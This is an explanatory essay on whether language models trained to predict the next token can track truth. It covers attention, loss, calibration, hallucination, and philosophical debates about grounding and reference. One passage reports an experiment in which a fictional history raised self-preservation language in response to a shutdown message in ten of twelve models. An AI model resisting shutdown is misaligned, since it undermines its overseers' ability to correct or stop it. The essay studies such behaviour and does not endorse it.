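# Can next-token prediction yield grounded truth? Coherence, training density and the detection of missing facts

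## How a language model is trained and what it produces

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Some critics hold that a model trained this way can only make its text coherent, and that nothing in it detects a missing fact. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what the training rewards and what the network computes between receiving a question and producing an answer.

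### From text to a probability for every token

Before a language model processes text, a fixed procedure splits the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and replaces each token with its number in a list called the vocabulary. The vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 50,257 entries, and "induction" is number 14355. Some current vocabularies have more than 200,000 entries, according to *Words as Difference Makers* (2026). Common English words are mostly single tokens, but the procedure splits words in other languages into smaller pieces. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy.

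Each number then identifies a row in a large table, the embedding matrix. The row is a vector, a list of thousands of numbers that can be pictured as a point in a space with as many dimensions. Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, gives 4,096 numbers per token for a small academic model and estimates 16,000 to 20,000 for the largest models of 2025. Tokens that appear in similar contexts in the corpus end up near each other, so "sweet" is closer to "honey" than to "soup". The essay *What Large Language Models Know* (2024), which blames the falsehoods of language models on their design, describes these vectors as coming from a ready-made table of word statistics. That description is out of date for most large models, which learn the embedding matrix from scratch along with all their other weights (the adjustable numbers in the network), as *Understanding Transformers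 and Attention Mechanisms* (2026) explains.

So far "bank" has the same vector beside a river as it has in a sentence about mortgages. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, sorts this out with a mechanism called attention. From the vector at each position $i$ it computes three further vectors by multiplying with learned matrices: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

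$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key vector, and dividing by its square root only keeps the scores in a manageable range. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate attention with a sentence that begins "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". At "it", attention draws heavily on both "chicken" and "road", which is sensible because the sentence could continue with "was too tired", describing the chicken, or "was too wide", describing the road.

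Each layer runs many such attention computations in parallel. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately, and the layer adds its results to the vector it received. A model stacks dozens of these layers, and Press estimates that the largest have over a hundred. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state, and "embedding space" in the wider sense includes these hidden states as well as the rows of the first table. The model uses only the hidden state at the last position after the last layer to predict the next token, so an unfamiliar name in the question must change that vector to affect the prediction.

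One more matrix converts this final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, known as a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$q(w) = \frac{e^{z_w/\tau}}{\sum_{w'} e^{z_{w'}/\tau}}$$

The number $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. Jurafsky and Martin work through the phrase "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four words:

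| Next word | Logit | Probability, τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 |

A separate step picks one token. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, which tends to produce dull and repetitive text. Most systems therefore sample a token at random according to the probabilities, usually at a temperature that makes unlikely tokens even less likely. The system adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the whole computation for the next one. It stops when it picks a special end marker, which is part of the vocabulary and has a probability at every step.

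### What the training rewards

Before training the weights are arbitrary and so are the predictions. Next-token prediction improves them by running the model over a corpus and charging it, at every position, for the probability it failed to give to the token that really came next. For a passage of $T$ predictions the charge, called the cross-entropy loss, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q(w_{t+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_t)$$

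With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.44 on the right token gives a loss of 0.82, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. After each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The model predicts from the actual preceding text rather than its own earlier guesses, and a single pass yields a prediction at every position in the passage. Nothing in the loss formula refers to the world, because the right token is whichever one the writer of the passage put next.

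It is possible to say exactly what would minimise this loss. Fix a context $c$, and let $p(w \mid c)$ be the share of cases in which the text continues with token $w$. The average loss on that context splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_w p(w \mid c)\log q(w \mid c) \;=\; H(p) \;+\; \sum_w p(w \mid c)\log\frac{p(w \mid c)}{q(w \mid c)}$$

The first part, the entropy $H(p)$, measures how unpredictable the text is and does not depend on the model. The second part is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. Ideal next-token training would therefore produce the conditional distribution of the corpus, which gives each possible continuation a probability equal to how often it follows that context in the text.

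Real models fall short of the ideal, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that an exact match would take a prohibitive amount of data. The loss sets no target for a context that never occurs in training. The model still returns a distribution, because the formula always returns one, but that distribution depends on weights fitted to other contexts.

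The same researchers, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, think people make too much of word-by-word generation, which is also how humans speak. Multiplying the next-token probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text, so a next-token predictor is also a model of complete documents. They attribute errors to fitting a distribution of language, regardless of the order in which the words are produced.

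### Two birthdays

Suppose the phrase "X was born on" appears a thousand times in the training corpus for one well-known person, followed 970 times by the correct date, 14 March, and 30 times by 15 March, an error that a few websites copied from each other. If we treat the date as a single prediction, the average loss is lowest, at about 0.13, when the model gives the correct date a probability of 0.97 and the wrong one 0.03. A model that gave them 0.999 and 0.001 would have a higher loss, about 0.21. Training therefore rewards the model for matching the proportions in the text, including the errors. For a much-discussed person that is usually good enough, and nearly every sampled answer is correct.

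When the corpus never mentions a person, the model can learn from other biographies that a date belongs here, but not which date. If it spreads its probability evenly over 365 days, each gets 0.0027, and the loss averages 5.9 over many such people. If it instead assigns 0.9 to one arbitrary date and spreads the rest evenly, the average rises to about 8.2. Minimising loss therefore favours the even distribution, although a real model's distribution would be less even. Sampling from the even distribution still produces a specific date, which is wrong 364 times in 365.

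The model's probability distribution over possible answers has a single peak in one case and is nearly flat in the other, but a reader who sees only one answer, such as "14 March" or "9 August", cannot tell which kind of distribution it came from. Asking again can help. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since he was born in the autumn.

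The model could have printed "I don't know", which has a probability like any other sequence of tokens, but a date can still be the more likely output. Suppose that 2% of sentences of this type in the corpus continue "an unknown date". A model that has learned this gives the phrase a probability of 0.02 and spreads the other 0.98 over the days of the year, about 0.0027 each. The complete phrase is then about seven times as likely as any single date, but sampling still produces a date 98% of the time. Greedy decoding also produces a date if dates begin with the month, because "March" as a first token has the combined probability of its 31 days, about 0.083. That is higher than the 0.02 for "an", and only dates remain once "March" has been chosen.

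A model trained only to predict the next token can produce admissions of ignorance, about as often as they appear in similar contexts in its training text. They are probably rare for birthdays, since people who do not know a stranger's birthday seldom write about it.

### Base model, assistant and system

Next-token training on a large corpus produces a base model, which makes a poor assistant because it can respond to a request with a reasonable continuation of the text that is useless as an answer. Jurafsky and Martin give examples from early GPT models. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model wrote another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Asked to translate "The small dog" into French, it continued in English, writing that the dog crossed the road.

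Post-training turns the base model into one that answers questions and follows instructions. It commonly begins with instruction tuning, which keeps the cross-entropy loss but applies it to example responses to instructions. Preference training then uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and shifts probability from the rejected response to the chosen one. A further stage rewards correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as mathematics problems. These later stages can directly raise or lower the probability of "I don't know". In one widely used preference dataset, for example, a rejected response begins by admitting ignorance of what malaria is, while the chosen response quotes a public health agency.

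At first, post-training used far less computation than the original training. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, a guide for engineers, cites figures of about 65 units of computation for post-training InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant built on GPT-3, and 3,640 for the original training. Post-training still matters to the argument because the description "trained only to continue text" fits a base model but not an assistant that has also been rewarded for correct answers, even though the assistant still computes a distribution and draws a token.

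Many products add a third element, retrieval or tool use, without changing the model's weights. Retrieval puts documents into the prompt before the model answers. Tool use lets the model call a search engine or a calculator by generating a token sequence that other software executes. Türkoğlu describes an early test of retrieval with questions about world leaders. With an index of Wikipedia from 2016, the system correctly named 70% of the leaders of 2016 and 4% of those of 2018. Swapping the index changed its answers without retraining. A correct answer from such a system may depend little on what the model learned from its corpus, so evidence about a product with search does not establish what the model can do alone.

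### Hallucination, calibration, probes and AUROC

A hallucination is a plausible, confidently stated falsehood. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and each made up a different answer, one of them "Perfect Guard Group Buy". A misspelling is an error but not a hallucination. Some researchers instead use the word for anything in an answer that a supplied document does not support, so even a true statement can be a hallucination in that sense.

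A model is well calibrated when the probabilities it gives match how often it is right. Similarly, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance. Next-token training encourages calibration because, if a model's probabilities for some class of texts are systematically too high, scaling them down lowers the loss. But a calibrated model can still hallucinate. If it doesn't know someone's birthday and gives each date a probability of 1 in 365, it is perfectly calibrated, since each date is right one time in 365, but nearly every date it produces is false. Post-training can also weaken calibration. In 2023, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward.

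A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect some property from a model's hidden states. For example, researchers might record the final hidden state for a thousand questions about real people and a thousand about invented ones, train a classifier to tell the two groups apart, and test it on new names. Success would show that the hidden states contain the distinction, but not that the model uses it when choosing a token.

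AUROC is a common measure of how well a signal of this kind separates two groups. It is the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. If a probe for familiarity gives three real people 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three invented people 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the real person scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, for an AUROC of 0.89. AUROC measures only the ranking. A system that uses the probe to decide which questions to decline also needs a cut-off, and in this example any cut-off would accept an invented person or reject a real one.

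## The argument that a text continuer cannot track truth

Richard Ackermann of RA Software in San Diego and Simeon Emanuilov of Sofia University argue that language models hallucinate by design. Their September 2025 paper, *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, borrows from Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher who held that people make sense of things through their involvement in a world, and so through time, mood and what they care about. Their December paper, *Incentives or Ontology?*, argues against OpenAI's explanation of hallucination and relies more on how transformers work.

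### Five premises

Ackermann and Emanuilov call the transformer a coherence engine: a system that extends a text so that each new token fits the ones before it, whether or not the result is true. An ontology is an account of what exists and how it hangs together. In its place, they argue, the model has only a pseudo-ontology, a network of distances between tokens in which "Socrates", "Plato" and "Athens" are neighbours because they often occur together in text. They describe this semantic space as flat, meaning that nothing from outside language, such as the order of events in time, rules out a continuation in advance. An ontological boundary is a region where the textual patterns run out or do not correspond to facts. Put in these terms, the argument has five premises:

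1. A transformer must always continue. It computes a next token and has no mechanism for withholding one.
2. Its training objective rewards coherence, not truth.
3. Its embedding space holds only relations among tokens, with no link to the things that the tokens stand for.
4. Where the training data are sparse, it interpolates, filling the gap with plausible detail.
5. Nothing inside it registers that it has left the dense region.

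They conclude that better training or incentives can make hallucination less frequent, but that only a check outside the model can eliminate it. In their tests, a fact database they call the Licensing Oracle blocked every false answer. But if a model could detect when its training data was too sparse and decline to answer, sparse data would reduce the number of questions it answered without making any answer false. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the first and last premises.

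The December paper is a reply to Kalai and colleagues, who argue that hallucination arises statistically from the training objective, persists because of evaluation incentives, and is not an inherent defect of language models. On their account, next-token training produces errors even when the corpus contains no falsehoods, because no pattern in the data allows a model to work out an arbitrary fact such as a stranger's birthday. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, since these appear constantly in the training data. Later training reduces the errors but does not eliminate them, because most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains.

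Ackermann and Emanuilov treat this mainly as a theory of incentives and leave out its first half. The two sides are closer on base models than the rebuttal suggests, since both expect a model trained only on next-token prediction to invent birthdays. They disagree about whether the network contains any information that could lead it to abstain on the right questions.

### Aristotle and Galileo

The main example in the September paper is a prompt that falsely states that Aristotle learned important lessons about celestial motion from Galileo, then asks how this influenced his philosophy. Aristotle died nearly nineteen centuries before Galileo was born, but a model may still describe how Galileo's telescope shaped Aristotle's picture of the heavens. Ackermann and Emanuilov attribute the error to the closeness of the tokens. Both names often occur in texts about astronomy and philosophy, so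 a story connecting them fits the theme, and nothing in a flat space rules out the impossible chronology. They argue that a human reader would reject the story from the start because of the order of time.

They add that the same model often gives the right dates when the prompt only asks when each man lived. So the model contains the dates but doesn't use them when the question is about influence. They also admit that current frontier models are less likely to make this mistake. They credit reinforcement learning and retrieval, which they call scaffolds and describe as filters over a space that stays flat.

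"Filter" is a poor description of reinforcement learning because, as Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, instruction tuning and preference training change the same weights that encode the model's knowledge and skills. One of Lin's cases is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. In the official app, a separate software filter on the company's servers interrupts answers about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. But the weights themselves also produce refusals, and outside groups had to retrain or edit the model to reduce them. Likewise, if a model without search now rejects the Galileo premise, the rejection comes from the transformer itself.

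A reply that begins by explaining that Aristotle lived long before Galileo fits the prompt as well as the false story does. A base model probably produces the story more often because most questions in a corpus have true premises and are usually followed by an explanation. Post-training on examples that correct the question can make such corrections more likely.

The example also fits badly with the premise that errors arise where data are sparse, because Ackermann and Emanuilov describe these tokens as densely clustered. So does another output they print, in which GPT-4 credits Marie Curie, who died in 1934, with discovering nuclear fission in 1950, even though few scientists have better coverage in text. In a third case, the prompt describes a flashlight in the drawer and batteries on the shelf, and the model answers that the flashlight is on the shelf. This answer contradicts the prompt,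 so it is a failure of coherence, which a coherence engine should avoid. The paper prints one output for each prompt and gives no failure rates, so these cases illustrate the theory more than they test it.

### Abstaining is also a continuation

A transformer has to emit some token, but in the birthday example it did not have to give a date. It could have produced "I don't know" or asked for more context. Kalai and colleagues mention the limiting case, a model that completes everything with "I don't know" and so produces no falsehoods. Such a model would be useless, but it could be a transformer, so the architecture alone does not force a false answer.

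In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov largely concede this. They accept that a model can learn to abstain, but regard its abstention as "just another token sequence", which appears when the context resembles earlier contexts in which abstention occurred. They object that the model abstains on the wrong occasions because its cues are unrelated to what it lacks. This objection differs from the claim that the model must answer, and it rests entirely on premise 5. The September paper also proposes future research on training objectives that reward withholding an answer. This is hard to reconcile with the December claim that no change of reward can address the cause, unless the proposal applies only to new architectures.

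Abstaining whenever a fact is missing from the data would be a bad policy too. Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, imagines a system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x. It should be able to work out 1 × 2 even if no record contains the answer. A useful model has to go beyond its data, and will sometimes be wrong when it does. The structural argument is therefore more plausible as a claim that generalising leads to errors than as a claim that models cannot abstain.

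### What the loss rewards

Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that the loss formula has no term for truth. Hallucination can also be defined mathematically without reference to truth. *Innovation* (2026) describes a framework, due to Kalai and Vempala, in which a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. In this sense, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it can produce statements absent from Wikipedia. In controlled experiments, *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) also found that the next-token objective did not filter out internally consistent falsehoods in the training data.

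But the loss rewards more than coherence. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), even people who had practiced for an hour or two predicted the next token worse than GPT-2-small, a model with only 117 million parameters. Yet people write more coherent text than GPT-2. The paper's explanation is that writing coherently requires only one reasonable continuation, while a low loss requires good probabilities for all of them, even for details that don't affect how coherent the text seems.

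"Canberra" and "Sydney" are equally coherent continuations of "The capital of Australia is", so a model that tracked only coherence could give each a probability of 0.5. If 95% of such sentences in the corpus continue with "Canberra" and 5% with "Sydney", that model has an average loss of 0.69, while one that matches the corpus has a loss of 0.20. Training pushes the model towards the right answer because most writers gave it.

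More generally, let $F(c)$ be the set of false continuations of a context $c$. A model that matched the corpus exactly, sampled at a temperature of 1, would produce a falsehood with probability

$$\Pr(\text{false} \mid c) = \sum_{w \in F(c)} p(w \mid c)$$

which is the share of false continuations in the corpus itself. If the corpus contains no errors, the sum is zero. This is why Kalai and colleagues can say that a perfect predictor, trained on unlimited error-free data, would generate no falsehoods. It would be reliable without any notion of truth, because the people who wrote its corpus had one. Ackermann and Emanuilov therefore go too far when they write that nothing in the objective "demands or even permits" tracking truth. It does not demand it, but it permits it wherever the text does.

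A coherent continuation can be incorrect when the corpus or the context leaves the right answer open. The corpus may repeat an error or never mention the fact, as with the two birthdays. The context may not show what sort of document the text comes from. A question about the healing power of crystals gets one answer on a medical site and another on a site that sells them, so a base model given only the question divides its probability between the two. Such cases are common because real corpora are finite and full of mistakes, but much of what people ask a model falls outside them.

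### Objective, architecture and trained behaviour

The September paper attributes the pressure towards coherence to four mechanisms and the result to the architecture, but only one of the four mechanisms is specific to transformers.

| Mechanism | What it belongs to | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Generating one token after another | The method of generation, which other network designs share | Another way of producing text |
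| Combining earlier tokens by attention | The transformer architecture | A different network design |
| Low loss for text that resembles the corpus | The next-token objective | A different corpus or training signal |
| High ratings for polished answers, low ones for refusals | Post-training | Different ratings |

Ackermann and Emanuilov write that attention's weighted sum suppresses contradiction, but the formula does not require this. The weights depend on how well queries match keys, and training sets the matrices that produce both, so a token that contradicts the rest of the prompt can receive as much weight as any other.

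Kalai and colleagues' example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, illustrates a failure caused by architecture. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", the model uses only "out of" to predict the next word. If the two prompts are equally common, it must get "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time, however much data it has. A transformer doesn't have this problem because it can use the pronoun earlier in the sentence. Ackermann and Emanuilov do not identify a comparable limitation that would make transformers hallucinate where another design with the same data would not.

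Comparing designs can also show that the objective is at fault. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, built a simple planning task that both a transformer and Mamba, a network without attention, failed to learn through next-token training. Training the model to predict several tokens in advance appeared to solve the problem, although they call that evidence preliminary. So next-token training can have defects that do not come from the transformer. The statistical argument about birthdays is more general still because, as Kalai and colleagues note, it does not rely on properties of transformers or of next-word prediction.

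Other critics attribute the indifference to truth to post-training. *The Polite Liar* (2025) draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, speech produced without concern for whether it is true, and argues that human feedback rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone but not truth. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measures indifference to truth with a new index and reports that training on human feedback is associated with higher indifference and more statements that are true but misleading. If so, the architecture cannot fully explain the indifference, because that training leaves the architecture unchanged. Raters can also reward accuracy. *Are language models rational?* (2024) notes that feedback can score an answer on grounds other than its match with the training text.

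In the Astral Codex Ten essay *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, Scott Alexander argues that a base model guesses at everything, like a student with nothing to lose. He therefore asks why a finished assistant ever declines to answer, rather than why it guesses, and concludes that companies train it to decline.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that this later training makes a model more than a text continuer, because it optimises the model for answering questions. They compare language models to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy because its makers redesigned it for play. WD-40, by contrast, remains a product for displacing water even though many people use it as a lubricant, because its makers do not seem to have changed it for that purpose. But the comparison concerns what a model is for, and a model's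 function is little evidence of its reliability. Training that optimises a model to please its users also gives it a new function, and pleasing people does not always require the truth.

### Replies to the structural argument

No published reply appears to address either paper by name, but philosophers had already criticised this kind of reasoning. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the "Redescription Fallacy" of concluding that a system lacks some capacity because its operations are merely statistical calculations or next-token predictions. The system may have the capacity even if that low-level description is accurate. *Incentives or Ontology?* reasons this way in places, for instance when it contrasts inference with pattern continuation and attributes only the latter to transformers.

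The September paper also predicts that errors will cluster where a continuation depends on the order of time, on mood or on the practical use of objects. Ackermann and Emanuilov suggest testing this on base models without retrieval or reinforcement learning. Their own experiment instead tests whether placing a fictional history before a message about being shut down changes a model's response. They ran twelve models ten times in each condition, and the history increased self-preservation language in ten of the models. This fits the idea that models continue the text they are given, but does not show whether a model detects a missing fact. They also treat a model's switching between right and wrong answers as a sign of flat semantic space, which makes it hard to say what result would count against the theory.

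A separate argument that hallucination is inevitable rests on a 2024 proof in computability theory, which showed that for any language model there is a possible world in which it makes infinitely many errors. Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, reply that the total probability of those errors can be made arbitrarily small if the training data are good and plentiful enough and the algorithm is suitable. They conclude that where hallucination is a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm. This answers the proof better than it answers Ackermann and Emanuilov, whose argument is about places where the data are not plentiful.

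Xu objects that the proof treats "I don't know" as an error, but still considers hallucination inevitable, for a reason that is not specific to transformers. Any system that generalises from a finite past, including a person, can be wrong about new cases. A second model trained to catch the errors also has to generalise, so it has the same problem. If Xu is right, a check is not reliable just because it is outside the model. The Licensing Oracle avoids this problem by looking facts up, but it is limited to the facts in its database.

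### The weak continuation signal

*Incentives or Ontology?* expands on premise 5 by describing what happens at an ontological boundary. A prompt can reach one by naming something the corpus barely mentions, or by asking for more specific detail than the patterns support. According to Ackermann and Emanuilov, the model then detects "only a weak continuation signal", not a void.

Taken literally, this contradicts the premise that nothing inside the model registers the change. If the signal is weak at the boundary and strong elsewhere, something in the network differs between the two cases, and later layers or a probe could in principle use that difference. The peaked and flat distributions for the two birthdays differ in this way. Ackermann and Emanuilov object that a transformer has no concept of the unknown, but it doesn't need one to use such a signal. A fuel gauge works without a concept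 of an empty tank, as long as the needle falls with the fuel and the driver responds to it.

Their better defence is that the signal is ambiguous, since thin coverage produces the same signal as missing or contradictory information. A flat distribution can have several causes. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, the text "I went out with my friend Mr." gives no clue to the name, so nobody could do better than guess a common surname. A request for the name of any French town also spreads the probability widely, but every answer may be correct. The signal may also be strong and the answer wrong, as when a corpus repeats a mistake or a prompt carries a false premise about well-known people.

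The next-token probability is therefore an imperfect measure of missing facts. But the model computes it from a hidden state containing thousands of numbers, and only measurement can show whether some pattern in them distinguishes a missing fact from a question with many good answers. Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that training could not teach a model to say "I don't know" in response to such a pattern, because a model abstains only in response to cues in its context. But a name that never appears in the corpus could itself be such a cue, if the network processes it differently from a familiar name.

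## What "grounded" means and what text-trained representations encode

A network that receives only text might still have some link to the things the text is about, depending on what counts as a link. Writers on language models use "grounded" to mean at least four things: that someone has seen or handled the thing being discussed, that a word refers to it through a chain of causes or earlier speakers, that a claim rests on evidence, or merely that an answer is correct.

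Suppose a surveyor, a student and a language model without search each write "The Danube is about 2,850 kilometres long." The surveyor measured the river, the student read an atlas, and the model learned the figure from its training text.

| Sense of "grounded" | Surveyor | Student | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor contact | Has seen and measured the river | Has seen other rivers and walked a kilometre | None |
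| Reference to the Danube | Yes | Yes, through the atlas and its makers | Disputed |
| Evidential warrant | Her own measurements | The atlas, if he remembers it | None that it can retrace |
| Accuracy | Correct | Correct | Correct |

Accuracy is the same in every column because the sentence is the same. If all three had swapped two digits and produced 2,580, any that referred to the Danube would have been wrong about it. So a critic who thinks a model's words refer to nothing can't also call its answers false, except in the sense that readers take them as claims and those claims are false.

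### Contact with the world

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the symbols in a computer could mean something to the computer itself, not only to the people who interpret them. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it by drawing on that language and on experience of the world, as code-breakers do when they decipher ancient scripts. But for someone with no first language, every definition leads only to more unknown characters.

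Harnad's proposed solution starts with perception. An "iconic" representation is an analogue copy of what an object projects onto the senses, and it lets a person judge how alike two horses look. A "categorical" representation keeps only the features that reliably distinguish horses from things they might be confused with, which is enough to name one. Once "horse" and "stripes" are grounded in this way, "zebra" can get its meaning from a description that combines them.

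So most words need no direct contact with the things they refer to. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a reply to two philosophers who are more optimistic about language models, Harnad estimates that a person needs to start with around 1,000 grounded words and can learn the rest of a dictionary from definitions. The student in the river example has such a starting set even if he has never been near the Danube. A model trained only on text has none, and Harnad denies that more text could supply one, although he thinks a robot that learned to recognise and handle things might acquire it.

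Even if Harnad is right about meaning, his argument explains few factual errors. Nobody perceives a length of 2,850 kilometres directly; the surveyor read instruments, and nearly everyone else who knows the length got it from text. Sensory experience would help a model far more with how a wet rope feels than with lengths, birthdays or capitals.

Harnad (2025), in *Language writ large*, goes further and describes sensorimotor grounding as the capacity that lets humans combine words into propositions with truth-values. On that view, a model's sentence has no truth-value of its own. But its readers can still look up the river, and a pattern inside the network could differ between sentences they would find correct and sentences they would find wrong.

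### Reference without contact

Many philosophers of language hold that a speaker can refer to something while knowing almost nothing about it. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this view, known as externalism, to language models. They imagine a logic student called Luke whose only information about the mathematician Peano is the false claim that he proved arithmetic incomplete, a result that is actually Gödel's. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, whereas the same letters traced in the sand by chance by ants would not refer to anyone.

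Luke has no true and substantial belief about Peano, so his beliefs can't explain why he refers to Peano and the ants don't. Mandelkern and Linzen's explanation is that he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back, speaker by speaker, to Peano himself. Similarly, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm", because they defer to those who can. A model's training text has the same kind of history, whether or not the model has access to it. Mandelkern and Linzen don't conclude that models refer. They think that depends on whether a model counts as part of the linguistic community, and they find the usual reasons for excluding it unconvincing.

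One of those reasons is that referring requires an intention. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that externalism shows a speaker can intend to refer to something without knowing its nature, but not that the intention is unnecessary. Mandelkern and Linzen have a good answer to a demanding version of this requirement. In their example, Luke intends to talk about whoever proved incompleteness and still ends up talking about Peano. But the example doesn't rule out a weaker requirement, that the speaker intend to use the name as others do.

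In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask about a network's internal states rather than speakers' intentions. They argue that Harnad's worry also applies to systems that manipulate vectors instead of symbols. They distinguish five uses of "grounding" and focus on reference, because linking a word to a sensory image or to other words only connects one representation with another. In a 2026 summary, they set two conditions for an internal state to refer. The state must carry information about something in the world, possibly through a long chain, and evolution, learning or training must have selected it because carrying that information helped the system succeed.

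For the Danube, the chain runs from the river through surveyors, atlases and web pages to the weights. If post-training then rewards correct answers about rivers, and a hidden state persists because it helps produce them, both conditions hold. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough. They also conclude that cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding, because a model could process pixels without learning to represent anything beyond patterns in them.

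A commenter on the summary objected that engineers also tune the states of a simple industrial controller to guide successful behaviour, which suggests that the conditions are easy to meet. The objection is less damaging than it sounds, because Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that a system with referring states understands anything or has a conception of truth. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, accepts that reference is the relevant sense of grounding but holds that the problem is unsolved.

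This dispute about reference matters less to the reliability of language models than its length suggests, because a speaker can refer to something and still be wrong about it. Luke, for example, refers to Peano but is wrong about him. If models refer as easily as Luke does, they can make false claims just as easily.

### The octopus on the cable

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages by telegraph. A superintelligent octopus taps the undersea cable. It knows no English but learns the statistical patterns of the signals, then cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways itself. Their argument has five steps:

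1. The octopus receives only form, the signals themselves, and never meets the things that the castaways write about.
2. Meaning is a relation between an expression and what its user intends to communicate, which usually concerns something other than language.
3. The signals alone do not reveal that relation.
4. The octopus therefore can't learn what the messages mean, however well it learns their patterns.
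5. Sooner or later this will show, for example when a castaway asks how to build a coconut catapult.

The prediction in the last step has held up least well. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models often give plausible answers to questions of this sort, so in their retelling of the thought experiment the castaways might never notice the substitution. The octopus also had much less to learn from than a model does, because two castaways may never have discussed catapults, while the web holds thousands of descriptions of catapults, ropes and coconuts. A plausible design can still fail when somebody builds it, but whether a model's designs fall short in this way is a question for testing.

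Bender and Koller ask whether a system could learn the relation between words and the world from form alone. In their reply, Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether the system's words stand in that relation. When the octopus sends "coconut", the signal has a history that leads back to coconuts, even if the octopus knows nothing of that history. Both sides could be right, since the word might refer without the octopus understanding it.

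The third step matters most for factual accuracy, and it is only partly true. The signals do not show the octopus what water is. But if messages about rain regularly precede messages about full barrels, the octopus can learn to predict full barrels, and it will be right because rain fills barrels. If the castaways have often mentioned a spring on the north shore, it can also tell one of them where to find fresh water. It cannot report that the spring dried up this morning, because nobody has telegraphed that yet. So a system without any understanding could be accurate about stable facts that people often write down, but it would miss facts that nobody has written down.

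### Evidence for a claim

Kelly argues in *Statistical Structure and the Failure of Pointing* that a language model, even when it is right, has nothing comparable to the surveyor's measurements or the student's atlas to point to. Kelly calls a claim grounded only if the process that produced it followed the evidence connecting the claim to its subject. On this account, training compresses text by keeping what recurs. A model learns the usual form of a citation well because it recurs in millions of documents. But the link between a particular citation and what its source contains occurs only once, so compression does not preserve it in a form that anyone could follow.

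Kelly concludes from this that scaling up a model can improve its accuracy and calibration but cannot make its claims rest on evidence in this sense, a limit Kelly calls the "Grounding Ceiling". Kelly thinks retrieval does not refute this claim, because it adds a separate mechanism for finding documents. Kelly also considers the argument compatible with Coelho Mollo and Millière's, since a hidden state could refer to a river even if the model had no usable record of where its figure for the river's length came from.

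The argument is strongest for rare sources. If thousands of papers cite a famous experiment and describe its result, the pairing of citation and result does recur, and a model can learn it like any other regularity. Kelly can answer that learning the pairing still doesn't let the model trace the result back to the experiment. That is true, but people are often in the same position. Most people who know the capital of Australia have forgotten where they learned it, and few would say that this makes their belief unwarranted. Philosophers who think that a reliable process is enough for warrant could also count what a model has learned as warranted, at least on topics where it is reliable.

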